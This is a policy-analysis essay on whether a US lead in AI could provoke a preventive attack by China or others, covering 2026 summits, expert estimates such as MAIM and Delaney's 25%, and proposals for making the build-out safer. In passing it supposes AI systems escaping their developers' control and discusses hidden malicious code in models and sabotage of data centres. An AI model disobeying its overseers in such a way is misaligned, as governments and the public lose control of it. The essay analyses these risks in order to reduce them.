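Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. At their May meeting in Beijing, they discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, but signed no agreement on it. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to buy time and to head off new tariffs and export controls. Buying time makes sense for a country that expects its position to improve, but would do little for one that expected to fall permanently behind.

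The Washington summit in September produced the clearest agreement. The two governments issued separate statements with nearly identical wording, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

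The statements differ on two small points. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government "in" November. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, but the Chinese statement still called it AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

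The accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, match less well. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It says Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI "under human control". President Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in 2024, when both governments said publicly that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

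Even a firm agreement of this kind would not address preventive attack, because a human leader would order it. The incident channel could help if each side feared that the other had caused an accident, but it does nothing to assure China that America won't exploit a larger lead later, which is the commitment problem.

The American rule on renting chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's account does not mention the rule, and on trade it reports only that Xi asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. China's government might have protested more loudly if it had thought the rule would settle the contest, but Xi may also have been saving his objections for the two leaders' next meeting, due in Miami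 in mid-December.

### What Chinese leaders appear to believe about AGI

CNAS's report on AGI considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

China's official "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting AI into factories, offices and public services, and sets a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. The Communist Party's Politburo did call for attention to AGI in April 2023, although the Chinese phrase it used can also mean general-purpose AI. Some company founders are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that AGI is the company's goal.

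Chinese commentary is more confident than fearful. In July 2026, state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). They expected tighter American controls but thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If Xi's advisers agree, they see no approaching defeat that would justify a war. But state media would be unlikely to tell the public that the country was losing, so this is weak evidence of what officials say in private.

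China's failure to order many H200s is better evidence, because China gave up something useful. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would want every chip it could get, while one that expected a contest of ten or twenty years might accept weaker chips now to build up its own industry. However, if smuggled and rented chips were plentiful, China would have given up much less by turning down H200s.

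### What four years without an attack can show

No rival has attacked the United States over its lead since 2022, which counts against the view that a visible lead is enough to provoke an attack. If the annual chance of attack had been 50%, the chance of four years without one would have been only 6%. It would have been 81% at an annual risk of 5%, and 96% at 1%. Four years without an attack are therefore too few to show whether the danger is serious or slight.

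The absence of any known preventive attack so far may not test the claim that the lag invites one, because there is little sign that Chinese leaders expect the American lead to become decisive. Even if they did, bargaining theory predicts that they might wait until the last moment when an attack would still work. Fear of nuclear retaliation could also have deterred them, whatever they thought about AI. And successful sabotage would not appear in the public record if the victim mistook it for a fault, as Iran's engineers apparently did with Stuxnet.

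The record so far offers more evidence about the alternatives to attack than about attack itself. China has copied models, bought and smuggled chips, made its own chips, and used its control of minerals as leverage. It has stayed within months of the best American software, so it has had little need for force. The new limits on renting chips may change that after February 2027, if they work and the gap widens. Signs that China had started to see the lead as decisive might include a rush to buy any available chips, an end to open-weight releases, or a sudden effort to move AI work into protected military sites.

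## Expert assessments of the risk of preventive attack

Few experts have estimated the probability that a lead in AI will provoke an attack. Most reason from the theory and history already described. They disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind, which may range from sabotage that delays a project by a few months to a war between nuclear powers.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

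The best-known prediction that rivals will attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect other governments to sabotage the project, starting with covert operations that spoil a training run and, if necessary, going on to destroy data centres or power plants.

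Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name is a loose analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

Their argument adds a motive that the bargaining models leave out. In those models, the leader could prevent war if it could bind itself not to exploit its future strength. But a rival that fears a loss of control over AI might attack even a leader it trusted completely, because the leader can't guarantee that its AI will obey.

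MAIM is also a theory of deterrence. If the threat of sabotage makes governments slow down, nobody has to carry out the threat, much as in the transparent case Debs and Monteiro describe. Years without an attack are therefore weak evidence for or against the theory. A government that slowed its AI industry because it feared sabotage would be better evidence, but none is known to have done so.

### Delaney's estimate

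Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, and gives a rough credence for each premise:

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
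2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three credences gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they aren't, because the second and third credences are conditional on the earlier premises being true.

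The 25% is the chance that China's actions delay American AI by at least six months and the United States gives way, not the chance of a war. Delaney's first two premises imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China fears disempowerment and causes such a delay. That leaves a 17% chance (0.42 × 0.4) that China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down. War is most likely in those cases, but not certain, since the United States might carry on in underground data centres.

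Sabotage probably accounts for most of the 42%. Delaney lists six kinds of action in order of increasing severity: cyberattacks, untraceable sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the continent. Untraceable sabotage might mean hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection. Delaney thinks the most severe actions are much less likely than the least severe but doesn't estimate the likelihood of each. As a purely hypothetical example, if one in ten successful campaigns included missiles, the chance of a missile attack would be about 4%.

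The credences rest on judgements about which reasonable people could differ widely. On the first premise, rated at 70%, Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely, but notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. On the second, China has little reason to trust an all-powerful United States, but it would fear retaliation and might expect to catch up. On the third, American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but Washington might still think China was bluffing, since little action followed many of China's past "final warnings". Lowering all three credences by ten points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising them by ten points would increase it to 39%.

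A six-month delay could erase the American lead in AI software, which is now about six months, if Chinese laboratories kept working. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

Delaney's estimate leaves out attacks that cause shorter delays and attacks by other countries. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. That puts Russia closer to Japan's position in 1941, although Russia's large nuclear arsenal gives it protection that Japan lacked.

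Delaney's window for attack also comes earlier than the lag, while superintelligence is still in development. If progress is too fast, China won't notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. In between, when the final acceleration takes months to years, China has both a reason and time to respond. The lag begins only once the leader has the decisive software and is still turning it into weapons. Destroying data centres at that point would limit how many copies of the model the leader could run, but the leader would probably still have the model.

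### Why the leader might be the attacker

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined three scenarios in a May 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one.

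RAND later published a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It still rates the probability of war as low, but it compares preventive "attacks" instead of preventive wars, and an attack can be a limited strike that never grows into a war. RAND's low estimate therefore applies only to war, while its comparison between the two motives covers a wider range of military action. Delaney could be right that serious sabotage is quite likely even if RAND is right that war is unlikely.

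If Burdette and Demelash are right, the attacker during the lag may be the leader rather than its rival. Suppose the leader reaches AGI in month 6 of the original timeline and its rival is seven months behind. The leader can expect to lose its monopoly in month 13, years before its first new weapons arrive. To keep the monopoly by force, it would have to attack within those seven months with the forces it already has, so its slow build-out would be no reason to wait. The United States faced a similar choice during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack.

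A longer monopoly would be a bigger problem for the claim. If the leader still had the only AGI in year 5, it could wait until its new weapons were in service and then attack from a much stronger position. The danger would then peak after the lag ended, which Bas and Coe's model allows.

The leader also plans strikes in *AI 2027*, a scenario that several groups have turned into tabletop exercises. With American AI ahead in the summer of 2027, the Pentagon draws up contingency plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. It never carries them out, and the two countries reach a deal in both of the scenario's endings. Scenarios like this are evidence of which events informed forecasters find plausible, but not of how likely those events are.

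### Beliefs about AI and the speed of its spread

*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in the later RAND version: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well each preventive strategy would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable includes the fear in Fearon's model that a stronger rival will make excessive demands.

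According to RAND, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), similarly attribute the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

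Clark points out that this creates a dilemma for government advisers. A president needs to understand what AI might do in order to prepare for it, but one who is convinced that AI will decide the balance of power has more reason to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant is also risky, because they may suddenly learn what AI might do in the middle of a crisis.

In Clark's summary, RAND also expects the risk to fall if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because other countries may feel they have time to catch up. This directly challenges the claim about the lag, which treats the same slowness as dangerous because it gives the rival time to attack. A long lag can give the rival a longer opportunity to attack while also weakening its motive, and the result depends on whether the rival uses the time to catch up.

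### Stokes on intervening against China

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report that considers American intervention against Chinese AI. He divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Because he is writing for US policymakers, he pays particular attention to what the United States should do if China develops AGI first.

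Stokes's phases track progress in AI software rather than fielded weapons. If the second country reaches AGI seven months after the first, the third phase, in which only one country has AGI, lasts just seven months, and nearly all of the military build-out happens after both countries have it. That phase would have to last for years before the lag between software and weapons could give the other country much reason to attack.

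Stokes doesn't assume that AGI would bring dominance. A country that had it would still need to use it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and he thinks turning AGI into power might sometimes be unworkable. But he wants the US government to prepare for the possibility that a country succeeds.

In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes's report, which says that a country that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, but according to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, he describes bombing as the most dangerous option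 and the one most likely to lead to war.

Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI. He does not call for bombing China, although some of the coverage implies that he does. If it takes years to turn AGI into weapons, theft is a much better response than bombing. A stolen model would let the United States begin its own build-out within months of China's, whereas a raid could start a war and still leave China with copies of the model.

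William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, criticised the proposal, saying that striking Chinese data centres over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". On 4 September the Chinese news portal China.com reported in a headline that an American think tank had proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres. The headline began with "extremely reckless" in quotation marks, probably a translation of Hartung's remark. Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly, and Xi still met Trump in Washington later that month.

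A headline like this may still matter, because one of RAND's four variables is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable, and Chinese readers who believe Washington is preparing to bomb them will think it more likely. Even an American exercise in which the players decided against a strike could have the same effect if China learned of it.

### The danger of attack as an argument against racing

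Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of attack is a reason not to race to build superintelligence. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but that advantage would also give other countries a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. If there were no such advantage, winning would be worth much less. They add that a race makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and that a winning government could use it to undermine democracy at home.

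On this view, the two countries face what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each prefers mutual restraint to a race but will race if it doubts that the other is holding back. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this corresponds to the case where haste harms both countries more than either could gain by accelerating alone. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A government that thinks the dangers are small won't accept their premise, and one that does accept it still has to find out whether the other side is cheating.

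If the winner of the race needs five years to field its new weapons, it remains exposed to attack during that time, which makes racing look worse than Katzke and Futerman suggest. But the loser also has those five years to build or steal equivalent software, which makes the winner's victory less decisive and gives the loser less reason to attack.

### The sceptics

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing might work better, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over "ostensibly harmless activity".

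For this last point, Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette and Demelash, as well as a 2025 post by Delaney and Peter Wildeford, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Delaney's 25% is consistent with that title, since it implies a 75% chance that sabotage will not make the United States back down after a delay of six months or more.

An attacker would also have trouble choosing when to act. Delaney considers the point when AI begins to improve itself as a possible red line, but that change would probably be gradual. The leader could add computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never did so. An attacker could also begin with minor sabotage to show that it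 was serious. That would leave time to negotiate, but it would also give the leader warning to start protecting its data centres.

The experts disagree sharply about whether an attack would work. The RAND researcher's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the MAIM threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing power is still centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. Both may be right, because they are considering different tasks. An attack on a single site might be enough to spoil one company's training run, but other companies would keep working, so stopping a whole country's AI industry would require attacks on a great many sites.

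China would find a limited missile strike on the American mainland especially difficult because, as Delaney notes, the United States could not tell whether the long-range missiles China might use carried conventional or nuclear warheads. China therefore has few options between deniable sabotage and nuclear weapons. Data centres closer to an enemy are much easier to hit, as Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf showed. The United States could attempt a conventional strike on China more easily, because it has bombers, submarines and bases within reach. This difference fits Stokes's scenario better than Delaney's.

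An attacker might be able to lengthen the absorption lag without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be afraid to use them for sensitive work. Armed forces that suspected a hidden flaw would have to search for it before they trusted the model in combat. Either tactic would be far less likely than a missile strike to provoke a war.

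Rendall and colleagues think disbelief in superintelligence makes preventive war less likely, although it may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Their main exception is a case in which a rival's best models were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. However, President Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missiles, while a government that suspected an intelligence explosion would probably have to act on reports from spies and estimates of computing power.

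Even sceptics such as Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, because of the island's chip plants. Delaney, another sceptic, says attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. President Johnson's advisers took the same view of attacking China's nuclear plants in 1964. A war over Taiwan might therefore be the most likely occasion for an attack on AI facilities, and it could start at any point in the build-out.

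### Which disagreements are about the lag

Most of these disagreements would remain even if a country could turn AI software into weapons overnight. Better estimates of how long factories take to build would not show whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, whether presidents will believe in it, or whether China could disrupt an American training run. They would help predict who would attack, because the leading country's reason to hurry depends on whether its monopoly will outlast the build-out.

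They would also help settle whether slow progress from software to weapons prevents an attack or only postpones it. In the bargaining illustration, the leader could keep the peace when the shift in power was gradual, but when it was abrupt, the attack was only postponed. RAND's optimism about slow diffusion fits the gradual case, and the claim about the lag fits the abrupt one.

When a rival might attack could depend on the weapon. Drones that reach units in batches would weaken the rival a little each year, and the rival could copy them in the meantime. A missile defence that is useless until it is nearly complete would change the balance of power much less until its last few years, and then change it a great deal. A rival watching both might tolerate the drones for years and still consider attacking as the missile defence neared completion.

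To test the claim against expert opinion, forecasters would have to estimate the risk separately for the months before the software lead becomes visible, each year of the build-out, and the years after the weapons enter service. None of these writers has made those estimates. Delaney's figures come closest to a forecast, but they concern attacks made before superintelligence exists.

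## Proposals for making the interval safer

A rival would attack during the lag only if it saw the lead, expected the lead to become decisive, could still stop it by force, and preferred the risk of war to waiting. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent the attack. Hiding the lead is the least promising approach, because the companies that build the models advertise them. Most proposals instead try to make the leader less frightening, make an attack less effective, make waiting less dangerous, or correct mistaken beliefs about the lead.

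### Making the leader's promises believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could overcome the commitment problem. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to prevent a war, not that it is the best one.

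An American promise of future restraint may be hard for China to trust, for two main reasons. A penalty that matters today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's aims can also change, because new people take office and power may change those already there. Any five-year build-out would include at least one American presidential election, so China would have to trust the promise without knowing which president would have to keep it.

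Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend as readily as a restrained one to avoid an early war. A penalty that applies only if the leading country breaks its word could help. In Patell and Guest's simplest model, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

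Patell and Guest discuss measures ranging from ordinary diplomacy to weapons nobody has built. They give a time only for hardware limits, and the other times in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | How it would restrain the leader | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks and public pledges | Show the leader's aims and stress shared benefits, such as progress against disease | Weeks |
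| Rules on sovereignty in the documents that define a model's behaviour | Train models to refuse to help destroy another state | Months |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Let more of Congress know about weapons designed with AI | About a year |
| A law on first strikes | Make the president consult Congress beforehand | One to five years |
| Limits built into AI chips | Block the most threatening abilities | Several years |
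| Chips held abroad as a deposit | Let the host country seize them if the leader attacks | Two to five years |
| Weapons that can't strike first | Remove the option of a surprise attack | Probably over five years |

The quick measures are fairly weak. Users often get round a model's rules, and anyone with the model's files can cheaply remove the training that makes it follow them. The Pentagon has also excluded Anthropic for refusing to allow "any lawful use" of its models, so it is unlikely to welcome a model that could refuse an order to attack.

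A law on first strikes would need careful wording. A failed 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by uncrewed weapons lasting an afternoon might not meet either condition. The country with the AI lead could also exploit its advantage through covert action, which a president might be able to avoid informing Congress about indefinitely under current rules.

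A deposit of chips would give the leader a material reason to keep its promise. The United States could house a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that decisions about where to build may become costly or impossible to reverse. This is usually a drawback, but here it would make the leader's promise more believable. However, a leader strong enough to dominate its rival might take the chips back by force.

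Weapons that can't strike first are technically harder to build. The easiest version would be a missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace, since it only has to track its own location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect that attack, and both countries would have reasons to feed it false information. The rival would also need proof that the leader wasn't building ordinary weapons. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

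They expect the measures available soon to fall short if the rival is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and that the leader wants to use it to destroy other states. But they think a real rival would probably be unsure of both, which makes restraint much more practical. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

The bargaining illustration supports this. Suppose a restrained leader would leave the rival with 5 after the shift, as much as the rival could get by fighting today, while an unrestrained leader would leave it only 1. If the shift is certain to arrive within a year, the rival attacks unless it is at least 86% confident that the leader will be restrained, even if the leader concedes the whole stake in the meantime. If the rival puts the chance of the shift at 20%, it needs to be only 31% confident. Talks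 and pledges might raise its confidence to 31%, but probably not to 86%.

### Making an attack less effective

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller discusses how to protect AI development from attack. The leader could shoot down incoming missiles, conceal important sites, reinforce them, or build enough spare capacity to survive losing some. Nearly all the costs come at the start, and partial protection may achieve little because the attacker can target whatever is still exposed.

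The United States has made little progress in securing its AI data centres. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that the government designate them as critical infrastructure and set minimum standards for their physical and cyber security. It also warns that regulation is concentrating the market and creating single points of failure for the whole country.

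Within a one-year lag, the leader could protect its knowledge much better than its production capacity. A company can copy its best model to several guarded sites in days, although every copy gives thieves another target. It can't quickly duplicate chip plants or even large power transformers. Spreading data centres abroad can also put them within an enemy's range, like the Amazon sites that Iran hit in the Gulf. A rival might also slow the build-out through propaganda, which *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests could inflame local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

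A more serious objection is that hardening can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, as it did in the bargaining illustration. If the leader announces in year 1 that its data centres will be safe by year 4, it tells the rival when the opportunity to attack will end. The danger is greatest when the programme is public, slow and likely to work.

The leader could reduce this danger by taking the quickest measures secretly and announcing them once they are complete. The rival would then learn of them only after its opportunity had passed. This should work for copying models but not for large construction projects, which satellites can see. For those, small steps would be safer than a sudden change. But halving a rival's 60% chance of winning would take more than five years at the fastest safe pace in the illustration, about 5.6 percentage points a year.

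The order of the work matters too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop them would have only missiles left, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly notes that governments can deter each other with sabotage only if security is strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Mueller thinks China might be content to let America reach AGI first and then exploit its research, so by blocking espionage, better security could also remove one of China's best reasons not to attack.

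In the same collection, Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies are years from reliably keeping out skilled state attackers. The rival could probably still steal or sabotage the leader's AI during a one-year lag, but it might lose both options during a five-year lag, so the leader would need to protect its buildings from physical attack by the time its networks were secure.

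Companies may refuse to pay for any of this while they are racing each other. Jackson (2026) replies in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive AI strategy. That argument is more persuasive to a government that expects a long contest than to a company trying to release the next model before its competitors. The government would probably have to require the work or pay for it.

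### Making it safer to wait

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

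Patell and Guest wrote the strategy for the country that is now ahead, but it could do even more to prevent an attack if the country behind adopted it. If China had decoys, jammers and other defences that could blunt new American weapons, it would have less to fear from letting America field them. The United States would then have to tolerate Chinese measures that reduced the value of its own lead. There is some precedent for this, since Patell and Guest note that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

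Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, makes a related case for mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants America to improve its intelligence on AI, avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, become resilient enough that nobody could gain by attacking first. He objects that mutual assured AI malfunction reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, rather than on a constant threat to strike first.

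A mutual promise would also cover an attack by the leader to protect its monopoly. The governments could announce it within weeks, perhaps through the AI dialogue they agreed to in September, but Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

Both RAND strategies could fail if AI advanced too fast for anyone to develop countermeasures. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, and that scientific discoveries and new products will take years to yield a real advantage. If Davidson and Houlden's estimates are right, Mazarr may be wrong about the software.

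Resilience strategies suit a long lag much better than a short one, because countermeasures have to keep up with the weapons in service, not with the models in a laboratory. If the leader needs five years to field a new weapon, the rival has much of that time to prepare a defence, which may be as simple as decoys or nets. If the leader needs only one year, the rival probably can't respond in time, given how slowly the US Replicator programme delivered even cheap drones.

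A government can also make waiting more attractive by increasing the harm an attacker can expect to suffer. Mueller doubts that threatening to destroy the attacker's data centres would be enough, because a state that was losing the race might accept the loss of data centres on both sides. Threats of retaliation also do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He therefore favours better methods of tracing cyberattacks and sabotage, which would threaten only attackers. The leader could improve these methods considerably within a year, although some sabotage would still look like an accident.

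### Correcting false beliefs

Openness reassures a rival that overestimates the lead but alarms one that underestimates it. In the bargaining illustration, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of a shift within a year above about 14%. Accurate information therefore prevents a war if the rival believes the chance is 20% when it is really 5%, and starts one if the rival believes it is 5% when it is really 20%.

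The leader can't reassure its rival by being open only when the facts are reassuring, because the rival would learn to treat silence as bad news. The leader could instead commit early to publishing test results on a fixed schedule, before anyone knows what they will show. This could begin within a year and would prevent some misjudgements, but it would still alarm the rival if the leader really was pulling far ahead. Mueller adds that openness about AI development can help an attacker as well as reassure a rival.

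Verification is harder than publication. Patell and Guest point out that the rival would need to confirm both that the models it knows about can't or won't help to destroy it and that no other powerful models exist. Ruling out other models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Neither kind of inspection is likely to be ready within a year, and even five years might not be enough.

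Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why countries would be less willing to accept inspections for AI than they were for nuclear energy. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But armies and businesses use the same AI models, so an inspector who examined one closely enough to check that a country was keeping its promise might also learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

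One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. A group of leading states and companies would agree that weapons should use distinct hardware, separate networks or identifiable software. Nuclear missiles and space rockets were deployed in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s they were easy to tell apart because the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still launched from above ground.

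This approach suits the lag because it would help a rival track the build-up of fielded power. If the rival could see that the leader had few AI-enabled weapons in service, it might be less likely to attack in response to a test score. But Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach AI milestones at nearly the same time. A leader several years ahead would have less reason to join, and its rival would have more reason to suspect hidden weapons. The group would also have to agree on standards and build equipment that meets them, which would take closer to five years than one.

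Mueller's least demanding suggestion is that the leading country avoid exaggerating how much AGI will change warfare. Officials could start immediately, but companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims, and they influence public expectations much more than the government does. If the leading country played down a real military advantage and the rival's spies found out, the rival would also find later reassurances harder to believe.
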